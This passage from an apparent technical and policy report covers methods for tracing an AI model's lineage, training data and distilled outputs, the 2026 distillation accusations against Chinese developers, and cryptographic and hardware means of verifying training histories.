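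Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on two collections containing more than 600 models in total, all with 4 billion weights or fewer. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were derived from the parent it named, and it caught 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. When they cut the controls to four chosen at random, the share of correct flags fell to 55 percent in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10 percent in the more varied collection, which included specialised medical and coding models.

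In the more varied collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derived models caught from 56 to 77 percent but lowered the share of accusations that were correct from 95 to 92 percent. With 500 prompts, a model has to lead the closest control by about 5 points to pass. With 2,000, it needs a lead of only about 2.6 points, and leads that small often come from similar training data. When the tester started with one particular parent in mind, nearly every accusation was correct.

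The method will probably miss a parent model if the developer heavily retrained the new model, and the researchers did not test it on models whose developers deliberately disguise the models' answers.

### Traces of the training order

The suspected parent model's developer has a record of the order in which the model was trained on its text, which outsiders usually lack. Models retain more of the text from late in training than from early in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test whether one model was built from another. A palimpsest is a parchment with new writing over earlier, half-erased text.

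The developer takes a random sample of passages from its training data and records when each one appeared in the training run. It then measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the developer divides this probability by the one an unrelated model assigns. It ranks the passages by this ratio and calculates the correlation between that ranking and their order in the run.

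Developers normally shuffle their training data. If the source's developer did so, a model unconnected to that training run can favour the late passages only by chance, even if it was trained on exactly the same text. This removes the weakness that the eleventh control exposed. Kuditipudi and colleagues also show that independently trained models with similar data can agree with each other more than a parent agrees with its descendant.

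One could calculate the p-value by reshuffling the recorded order many times and counting how often a random order gives a correlation at least as high. A formula gives the same answer faster. The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.0008 across 100,000 passages and below 10⁻²² across a million.

The researchers tested 41 derived models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers publish their training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three Pythia models that came closest to escaping detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text than their parents, so they had lost much of the capability they inherited. In one OLMo model, the test could still detect the order of the first pass through the data after another 2.3 trillion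 tokens of training. One Pythia model's documentation says that its developers removed duplicate documents from its training data, but the test indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that they had trained it on the version with the duplicates.

The test also works when the suspect model returns only text, because the developer can estimate the probabilities from its replies. A developer can even test text posted online, without access to the model that produced it. One way of doing this needs several hundred thousand tokens. The other needs only a few hundred but costs more, because the developer must retrain several copies of its own model on reshuffled data.

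The main difficulty is obtaining the ordered data. Developers often keep their training data secret, and if a company ran the test privately, outsiders would have to trust the result it announced. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles, so that a third party could check. A low p-value shows only that the suspect depends in some way on the source's training run, and a model trained on the source's answers might in principle show a faint dependence too.

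### Shared mistakes

Teachers who suspect copying look for identical wrong answers, because students can reach the same right answer independently. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to models. It is named after the family trees that scholars draw for manuscripts by tracing the variations that scribes passed on.

The tester needs the source model's weights, or at least the probability it gives to each possible answer, but only text from the suspect model. The tester asks the source 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public test of general knowledge, four times each, with the answer options in a different order each time. The tester discards most of the questions, keeping only those on which the source prefers the same wrong answer by a clear margin in most of the four versions and an unrelated model seldom chooses that answer. The 40 best questions become the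 source's fingerprint. The tester then asks the suspect all four versions of each and counts how many of the 160 replies repeat the source's mistake.

In one trial, the source model was Qwen 2.5 7B. On 40 carefully selected questions, its instruction-tuned descendant made the same choice as the source on 39, and a separately trained Qwen 3 model did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so careful selection made the descendant easier to tell apart from the separately trained model.

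The full test covered 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, in seven groups of related models from five families. They formed 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1 percent of the unrelated pairs, or about seven, Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8 percent). These rates apply to this collection, and the same threshold may not keep false alarms as rare for a new kind of model.

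Zhang and colleagues also ran the agreement test on their collection, giving each model its recommended prompt format, which was plain text for most of the base models and a chat layout for most of the others. They measured how often each test scored a randomly chosen related pair higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Stemma did so 96.7 percent of the time and the agreement test 55.6 percent, little better than the 50 percent expected by chance. When every model received plain text, the agreement test reached 98.8 percent and narrowly beat Stemma on this measure, though Stemma still caught more related pairs at the 1 percent false-alarm rate. A tester who uses agreement should therefore give every model the questions in the same format, which may be impossible with an online service that adds its own hidden instructions.

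The fingerprint questions come from a public test, so a developer could train a model to change its answers to them. Zhang and colleagues did not try the method on models trained this way, and they warn against using it as the sole basis for an accusation. A match also doesn't show which model came first. If Tern's model matches another company's, either may be the parent, or both may descend from a third. Release dates usually resolve this.

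None of the three studies tested a model with more than 14 billion weights, and the disputed Solar and Pangu models have 100 billion and 72 billion. The methods may work equally well on models that large, but the published error rates can't be assumed to apply to them.

### A name in the network traffic

A developer traced one product's origins without statistics. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2 as "frontier-level coding intelligence" and did not mention that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours the developer, known as Fynn, had routed Cursor's traffic through a program on their own machine and found the underlying model's identifier in plain text.

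Cursor confirmed the connection. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated the company and said that it used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. The complaint was therefore about Cursor not telling its customers, rather than about theft. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the next version, Composer 2.5, as also built on Kimi K2.5, so the disclosure did not change Cursor's approach.

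An identifier is convincing when the company confirms it, but it takes seconds to change, and a company with something to hide would change it. A tester would then have to examine the model itself. Cursor says about three quarters of the compute used to train Composer 2 went into training after the Moonshot base. That much retraining could well cause an agreement test to miss the connection, although the OLMo result suggests that Moonshot might still find traces of its training order.

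### Who did the work, and where

All of these tests link one model to another, but weights contain no record of which engineers ran the training, who paid for it or where the chips were. To conclude that a model derived from Kimi K3 is "partly Chinese", an investigator also needs Moonshot's release documents and evidence of where Moonshot did the work. Even then, the finding covers only the base model. A test of Harvey's Tenet against Kimi K3 should come out positive, but it would reveal nothing about the two months of legal training that Harvey added or about Harvey being an American company.

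A negative result doesn't prove that a developer trained a model from scratch, because testers can compare the model only with others available to them. If Tern had started from an unpublished model borrowed from a Hangzhou laboratory, every comparison with public models might come out negative. The compute shortfall would then be the only sign that part of the model's history was missing.

When a company has moved, the most useful comparison may be between its new model and one it built before the move. Suppose Tern Pte releases a model and assures a French ministry that a new team in Singapore trained it from scratch. If an investigator can obtain the weights of the model Tern built in Hangzhou, a high correlation across the large tables would show that the company had brought its old weights with it, which would also matter to Chinese export officials. A correlation near zero would support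 Tern's claim that the weights were new, but the engineers who built the old model could still have written the training code, chosen the data and supervised the run from Hangzhou.

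## Tracing training data and copied model outputs

The French ministry may ask what text Tern trained its model on, which it can't learn by comparing weights. It may care whether Tern had the right to use that text and whether another company's model wrote some of it. Published documents cover part of this, and tests on the finished model can add a little more.

### What developers have to publish

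The European Union's AI Act requires any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to describe their training data on their websites.

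| | EU summary | California documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones | Sources or owners, in a high-level summary |
| Scraped web pages | The top 10 percent of domains by amount of content | No list of sites |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, and for what kinds of material | Whether it bought or licensed any data |
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | Number of data points, in general ranges |
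| AI-generated data | Whether the developer used it, and which models on the market produced it | Whether the developer used it |
| Penalty | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the act itself |

Both documents lack detail. The middle EU range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the amount of training text for two models in the same range can differ by a factor of 10,000. A rights holder can look for a newspaper's domain in the list, but not for a particular article.

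The EU line on AI-generated data is the most useful one for tracing capabilities, because a developer who distilled another company's model is supposed to name that model there. A developer who did so secretly must either admit it or publish a false statement, which investigators can later compare with other evidence. The Commission has been able to demand documents and impose fines since 2 August 2026, but developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish. California would probably have to enforce its own act through its general law against unfair business practices. The AI company xAI sued in December 2025 to overturn the act, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets, and a federal judge refused in March to suspend it during the case.

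Neither duty depends on where the developer is based. Tern owed the EU a summary when its top company was in Hangzhou and still owes one, provided it offers its model in Europe. But moving can matter for copyright, because each country's law governs the copying done there. Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 lets companies copy works for computational analysis, including for profit, if they have lawful access to them, and a contract can't take that right away. Tern might be able to lawfully collect text in Singapore that it couldn't have collected elsewhere, but Chinese law still applies to text its engineers copied in Hangzhou.

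### Licences and the lineage of datasets

Many developers train partly on datasets that others compiled, and each dataset should come with a licence stating who may use it and for what. These conditions still apply when the data changes hands, so a new Singapore company that receives a dataset limited to academic research gets no wider rights than the old company had.

Licence labels on datasets are often missing or wrong. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their original sources and creators. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70 percent of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. A later audit by the same initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets from 67 countries. Fewer than a third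 of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80 percent of the source content in widely used datasets carried a restriction on commercial use. These restrictions evidently get lost when someone repackages the material under a more generous licence.

An investigator can use such an audit to find out who compiled a dataset, and sometimes whether a model wrote it. But the audit starts from the dataset, so the investigator first has to learn that Tern used it. Tern may have left the dataset out of its summary, or bought a private collection that no audit covers.

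### Testing whether a model saw a text

Membership inference is a way to test whether a given text was in a model's training data. Models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than similar text they have not seen, so the tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A low loss means the passage was easy to predict.

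Some passages are easy for every model to predict, so careful tests compare a model's loss on a passage with the loss of reference models trained without it. Suppose ten reference models have an average loss of 2.30 on a passage, with a typical variation of 0.15, and Tern's model has a loss of 1.90. Tern's loss is (2.30 − 1.90) ÷ 0.15, or about 2.7, typical variations below the average. That looks suspicious, but it could also mean that Tern's data included quotations from the passage or more writing of the same kind.

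In practice, tests of whether a model was trained on a particular document give weak evidence. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on models with up to 12 billion weights and found that most did barely better than guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used a method that needs much more computation, training many reference models of up to 1 billion weights. Given a random document from the training data and a random one from outside it, the method picked out the training document less than 70 percent of the time in practical settings, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

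Averaging results over many documents strengthens a weak signal. If the gap for one document is about a third of the typical variation between documents, the average gap for a hundred documents is more than three times the typical variation in that average. Averaging also magifies the effect of any other difference between the two sets of documents. If a publisher tests last year's articles against this year's, the model may predict last year's more accurately only because it learned about last year's events from other sources.

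*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection. An accuser needs to know how often the test would flag a model that had not trained on the text. Measuring this would require retraining Tern's model with everything the same except that text, which only Tern could do. The accuser can use reference models instead, but nobody can show that they are a good enough substitute.

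Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend planting randomly chosen text in advance. An author could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random to publish on a website, and keep the other 999 private. A model not trained on the published string would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it better than all the others. The training-order test has the same strength because the developer shuffles the training data at random. However, the author must publish the string before training, and a developer may filter out text that looks like gibberish.

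Long word-for-word reproduction is also good evidence that a model trained on a text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 50-token passages covering 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, each at least half the time. It is hard to see how a model could do this without training on the book's text, although that text may have come from pirated copies or fan sites rather than the publisher. Most documents leave no such trace, so a model's failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that it didn't train on it.

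### Why distillation leaves no shared weights

In distillation, the developer asks the teacher questions and trains the student on the answers. The student predicts each answer one token at a time, and the developer's software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more probable. This calculation doesn't use the teacher's weights, which never leave the owner's servers.

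Student and teacher can have different designs and different numbers of weights, so there may be no matching tables to compare. Any matching tables will normally be uncorrelated. A tester who finds no match between Tern's weights and Claude's therefore learns nothing about whether Tern trained on Claude's answers. Compute records also leave out the computation that produced the answers, because it ran on chips supplied by the teacher's owner.

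### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party services that masked their origin. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

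Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese developers had together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) extended the accusation to seven developers.

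| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
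| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; allegedly bought transcripts |

The totals cover different periods. DeepSeek's rate in July was about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's daily average over its three months. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already harvested.

Anthropic attributes the campaigns "with high confidence" on the basis of network addresses, payment methods and details attached to each request. In February it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax campaign fitted the company's published product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. These are the right kinds of evidence, but Anthropic has not published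 the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared account network alone doesn't identify a company.

Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax ran a reselling service to collect customers' exchanges with the models, using a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. Anthropic's evidence is that the service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. This evidence is weak on its own, because an ordinary reseller would also concentrate on models its customers can't buy directly. Ownership records, like those an investigator would seek for Tern, would be better evidence.

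According to the September report, Moonshot also passed customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as its own model's. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some users of outside coding tools. Someone testing such a service may therefore be testing Claude, and would find a close resemblance to Claude that the developer's own weights don't have. Testing the downloadable weights avoids this mistake.

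### Government responses and China's reply

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote a memo accusing foreign actors of large distillation campaigns. According to ASIS International, the memo warned that these actors could release products that seem to perform comparably on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting on intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

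In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Some dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But the list includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, while R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so using its answers required no false account. These problems don't refute the main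 accusation, but an investigator shouldn't rely on the advisory to establish which teacher model contributed to which student model.

China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry didn't address the fraudulent accounts, which the laboratories distinguish from ordinary distillation. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. AsiaOne notes that it is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

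Those terms are a contract between the laboratory and its customer. If Tern Technology in Hangzhou had broken them and Tern Pte then took over the model, Anthropic could cut off both companies but might struggle to sue Tern Pte, which never agreed to them. As of mid-October, the US government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The November restrictions on renting American chips affect the same companies, since large-scale distillation also takes compute.

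### Detection from account patterns

A provider usually can't recognise distillation from one request, because a question meant to produce training data may look like any other. In February the average was about 690 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Detection depends on connecting the accounts. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of the same narrow kind of request, synchronised timing and shared payment methods. Alibaba's campaign was more conspicuous, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from some 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 each.

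In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had reduced data harvesting by about 90 to 99 percent. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) describes limits on access to Claude's written reasoning, software that recognises attempts to extract it, and stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. The software wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, but a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day could still wrongly block several thousand.

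Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the reported fall doesn't account for any distillers who escaped detection. The fall does have some outside support, however. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of more effective safeguards against distillation.

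Account records belong to the provider, so outsiders have to trust its description of them. The records also don't show who later buys the outputs from a customer. SenseTime allegedly bought its transcripts from data vendors, so it would not have needed an account to get them. An investigator would look for the vendor's invoice instead.

### Detection from watermarked text

A provider can mark its model's text so that a student model trained on it carries a trace. In one common kind of watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine which quarter of the vocabulary to favour at each step. The provider's model then uses those words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words.

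*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student model trained on another model's watermarked answers picks up a weak trace of the watermark. In a test on a student with 7 billion weights, a tester with access to those weights could detect the trace with a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked.

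Suppose a tester collects 100,000 tokens from Tern's model, leaving out repeated phrases. Without any influence from the watermark, about 25,000 should be favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 137. If the tester counts 25,800, the excess is 5.8 standard deviations, and the probability of an excess that large by chance is about 3 in a billion. Nobody reading the text would notice that 25.8 percent of the words were favoured instead of 25 percent.

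This is stronger evidence than membership inference, because the secret key gives a known false-positive rate for models that never saw the text. But it works only if the provider was using the watermark when the student's developer collected the answers. Rewriting the answers or mixing them with a lot of other text weakens the trace. A positive result also doesn't prove intent, since people post model-written text on the web and Tern could have collected some by accident. The same problem applies to output in which a model claims to be another company's, such as DeepSeek-V3 sometimes calling itself ChatGPT.

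### Whose capability is it?

The case for crediting the teacher model depends on how well the student would perform without it. According to 许, students trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. Students given only summaries scored 71.8 percent, so training on the full reasoning added 8.6 points. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. A delay like Z.ai's would be expected if that were largely true.

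People familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In the week Z.ai's delay became public, the company released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. It said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. A student model must already be capable before it can learn much from difficult answers.

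The case for the student also has a philosophical side. Claude and GPT learned from text that millions of people wrote, yet hardly anyone says that their abilities originated with those writers. If supplying text doesn't make a novelist the origin of Claude's prose, it is not obvious why it should make Anthropic the origin of a student's reasoning. One answer is that the teacher's developer produced the finished skill and the student only copied it, whereas no single writer could do what Claude does. That answer works for a student that only imitates, but it is weaker if the student solves problems that its teacher can't.

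For most models, it makes sense to credit both the developer's own training and the copied outputs, in proportions that vary by skill. A developer could estimate these proportions by experiment. Suppose Tern's base model solves 30 of 100 programming tasks. Further training on solutions written by people raises this to 45, while training on the same number of solutions from a teacher model raises it to 60. The teacher's solutions then add 15 tasks beyond what the human-written ones add. This split is approximate because a weaker base model might have gained much less from the same solutions, so part of the gain depends on both models. Only Tern could run this experiment, and it has little reason to publish the result.

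The accusations also suggest that some models built on Chinese ones have earlier American origins. The American agencies say that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Harvey then trained further to make Tenet, an American legal product. If they are right, some of Tenet's reasoning came from Anthropic through Moonshot's model. Measuring how much would require Moonshot's training records or a version of Kimi K3 trained without Claude's answers.

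## Records and inspections that another country could trust

Tests on a finished model can't confirm Tern's claim to have trained from scratch in Singapore. A developer who keeps records during training could show the history directly. But Tern would have written those records itself, so the French ministry would want to know that Tern couldn't have written them after training and that someone outside Tern can check them.

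### Signatures and dates

The basic tool is a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. If one letter of the training text changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody can recover the text from the hash. Tern can therefore publish the hash of a dataset while keeping the dataset secret. If an inspector later sees the dataset, they can recalculate the hash to check whether it is the same file.

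A hash does not show when it was made. To establish the date, Tern has to put the hash somewhere Tern cannot edit, such as a public ledger, or email it to the ministry every week. Either method takes almost no data, since a typical hash is 32 bytes long however large the file is.

A digital signature links the hash to an identity. Tern signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first full version of its software for signing AI models of any size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed all of its own models that it publishes in its catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

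A signature shows who published a file, which may not be who made it. If Tern Pte signs a model that the Hangzhou engineers trained, the signature will correctly identify a Singapore company. To help establish origin, the signature has to cover statements about the training too. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists facts that a developer can record and tie to the model's hash, including the dataset versions, the training scripts, the type of chip and the start and end times. The list doesn't include the country where the chips were located or where the engineers worked, so an official would have to ask for those separately. OpenSSF describes training data sources and hardware as later additions to its signature format.

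Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, they download a compressed copy, usually made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of these copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to rebuild them exactly. The obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping. For four collections that disclosed most of the details, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit. Debian, a free operating system whose volunteers have worked on this problem for a decade, can rebuild more than 96 percent of its packages.

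### Component lists

A component list, or software bill of materials, records what went into a product. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum that an AI system's list should contain. This includes earlier models the developer used for fine-tuning or distillation, the source of each dataset, and hashes of the datasets and weights. The entry for a model's producer can name every company that worked on its pre-training and post-training. If Tern filled in all of this truthfully, the ministry would learn of any base model Tern had borrowed and any model it had distilled from.

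The list is voluntary, however, and its hardware entry covers the machines on which a system is deployed. Tern could complete every entry without mentioning the Malaysian data centre where it trained the model.

Current documentation falls well short of the G7 list. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. About 73 percent of the bills gave a licence and 39 percent named at least one dataset. The tool reads only model pages, so some publishers may have documented their data elsewhere.

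Even a complete list is only the developer's own statement. It helps an investigator mainly because signing and dating it commits Tern to one account, which officials can later compare with invoices, logs and ancestry tests.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the program

Hardware attestation lets another country rely less on the developer's word and more on the chipmaker's. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how it works on Nvidia's chips. At the factory, Nvidia builds a secret identity key into each chip. When the chip starts up, it combines this key with a measurement of its firmware to make a second key, and uses that second key to sign a report identifying the firmware and driver. A verifier checks the signature against a chain of five certificates that leads back to Nvidia.

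The main processor in the same machine can sign a measurement of the program it has loaded. It also encrypts the program's memory so that the data centre's operator cannot read or alter it. If the program hashes the training data as it reads it, hashes the final weights and signs both hashes, the ministry has evidence that a known program turned that data into those weights on genuine chips. Erfan and colleagues mention a research system, AICert, that links training settings, data and model in this way.

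In a study for the company Confidential.ai, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing slows AI work. Training on eight B200 chips took 10 to 13 percent longer because the chips had to encrypt the results they exchanged. Answering users' questions with a finished model had an overhead of only 1 to 3 percent. They tested a single machine, whereas a leading training run uses thousands, with much more traffic between them.

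Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds, and there is reason to doubt it when the data centre's owner is the suspect, because the owner has unlimited physical access to the equipment. Researchers have extracted signing keys from protected processors by physically tampering with the equipment. After one such attack, The Hacker News (2025) reported that both AMD and Intel consider physical attacks outside what their protection covers. Attestation is therefore fairly convincing if Tern's Malaysian landlord has no stake in the matter, but much less convincing if Tern or a friendly government owns the building.

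The verifier must also trust the manufacturer. A French ministry may trust Nvidia and Intel, but a Chinese ministry checking an American laboratory probably would not, and the US government would be just as wary of certificates from Huawei. An attestation report identifies a chip and a program, but not the people who gave the instructions. The same chip could, however, respond to a signal-delay check, which would tie the training to a region.

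### Rerunning part of the training

A verifier who distrusts both the developer and the chipmaker can repeat part of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers save checkpoints throughout a training run and record the order of the training data. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

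When a verifier reruns a developer's computation on a different type of chip, the results won't match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which a small calculation produces 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. These differences build up over many steps, so the verifier has to accept any result within a tolerance, and a dishonest developer can try to make changes small enough to fall within it.

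Proof of learning was designed to settle who owned a model, on the assumption that a cheater would want to spend less than the honest developer had spent on training. Later researchers found ways to fake passable logs for less, and a developer with government backing might be willing to spend more. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter goal, proof of training data, under which a false log should be impractical to produce at any realistic cost.

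The simplest way to cheat is to present somebody else's finished weights as one's own random starting point. Choi and colleagues prevent this by calculating the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, and changing one letter of the declared data would change both, so Tern could not pick starting weights that suited it.

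They also found a test that covers the whole run with little extra compute. Models memorize their most recent training text best, so each checkpoint should show strong memorization of the segment just before it. Checking 1 percent of the data this way adds about 1.3 percent to the compute used in training. In experiments on a model with 124 million weights, the test detected a training history assembled from two separate runs. It would probably also catch Tern if Tern had started from a Hangzhou laboratory's checkpoint and invented the earlier training history.

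The method has two serious gaps. It can miss a modest amount of data added in a few segments. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because those attempts don't exist yet when the developer fixes the seed. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in post-training, so this second gap matters more than it did in 2023.

#### How many segments to rerun

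Suppose 1 percent of the segments in Tern's log are false. A randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 0.99, so *k* reruns all miss the fraud with probability 0.99 to the power *k*. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment, this must be no more than 0.05:

*k* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The verifier needs 299 reruns. As with sampling chips, this number depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. The table assumes a run of 10,000 segments.

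| False segments | Reruns for a 95 percent chance | Part of the training repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 0.3 percent |
| 1 percent | 299 | 3 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 30 percent |

The formula slightly overstates the number of reruns needed if the verifier never picks the same segment twice. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, 299 reruns would take about 80,000 chip-hours, or 13 days on 256 chips. Shorter segments would reduce the computation for each rerun but require more checkpoints. One checkpoint of a model that size, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, takes up about 8 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill 80,000 terabytes.

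*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reduces the storage needed. The developer records a hash of each stage's checkpoints on a ledger, and a random number generated afterwards selects the segments to check. The developer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. The hashes must be recorded first because a developer who knew the selection in advance could train honestly on just those segments. Comparing statistics from the submitted run with those from the verifier's own reference run failed to detect invented records that copied genuine statistics, but the reruns caught them. The largest network tested had about 500,000 weights, and DeepSeek-V3 has more than a million times as many.

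A random sample is a poor way to find something small, such as a set of distillation examples that fits into one segment. An inspector who reruns 299 of 10,000 segments has a 3 percent chance of including that one. Choi and colleagues suggest starting with segments that have unusually large weight changes, which helps if the hidden data came from a different kind of source.

Researchers have started to apply reruns to larger models. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers a light fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights. Training took about six minutes, and a check that repeated 34 steps took almost two and a half minutes. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma trained models of up to 2 billion weights while software signed a compact fingerprint of every step, linked it to the previous one and reran occasional steps. Training took at most 19 percent longer and needed 11 percent more memory.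 The signing software is on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't extract or imitate it. That assumption is reasonable for their public research leaderboard, but a ministry shouldn't make it about a laboratory with help from a state's engineers.

### Proving a calculation without revealing it

Tern could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the ministry that a calculation gave the claimed result without revealing the numbers that went into it. Tern first publishes a commitment, which works much like a hash, to its data and weights. Its software then turns the calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that Tern holds numbers that satisfy all the equations and match the commitment. The ministry needs to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, but not Tern or a chipmaker.

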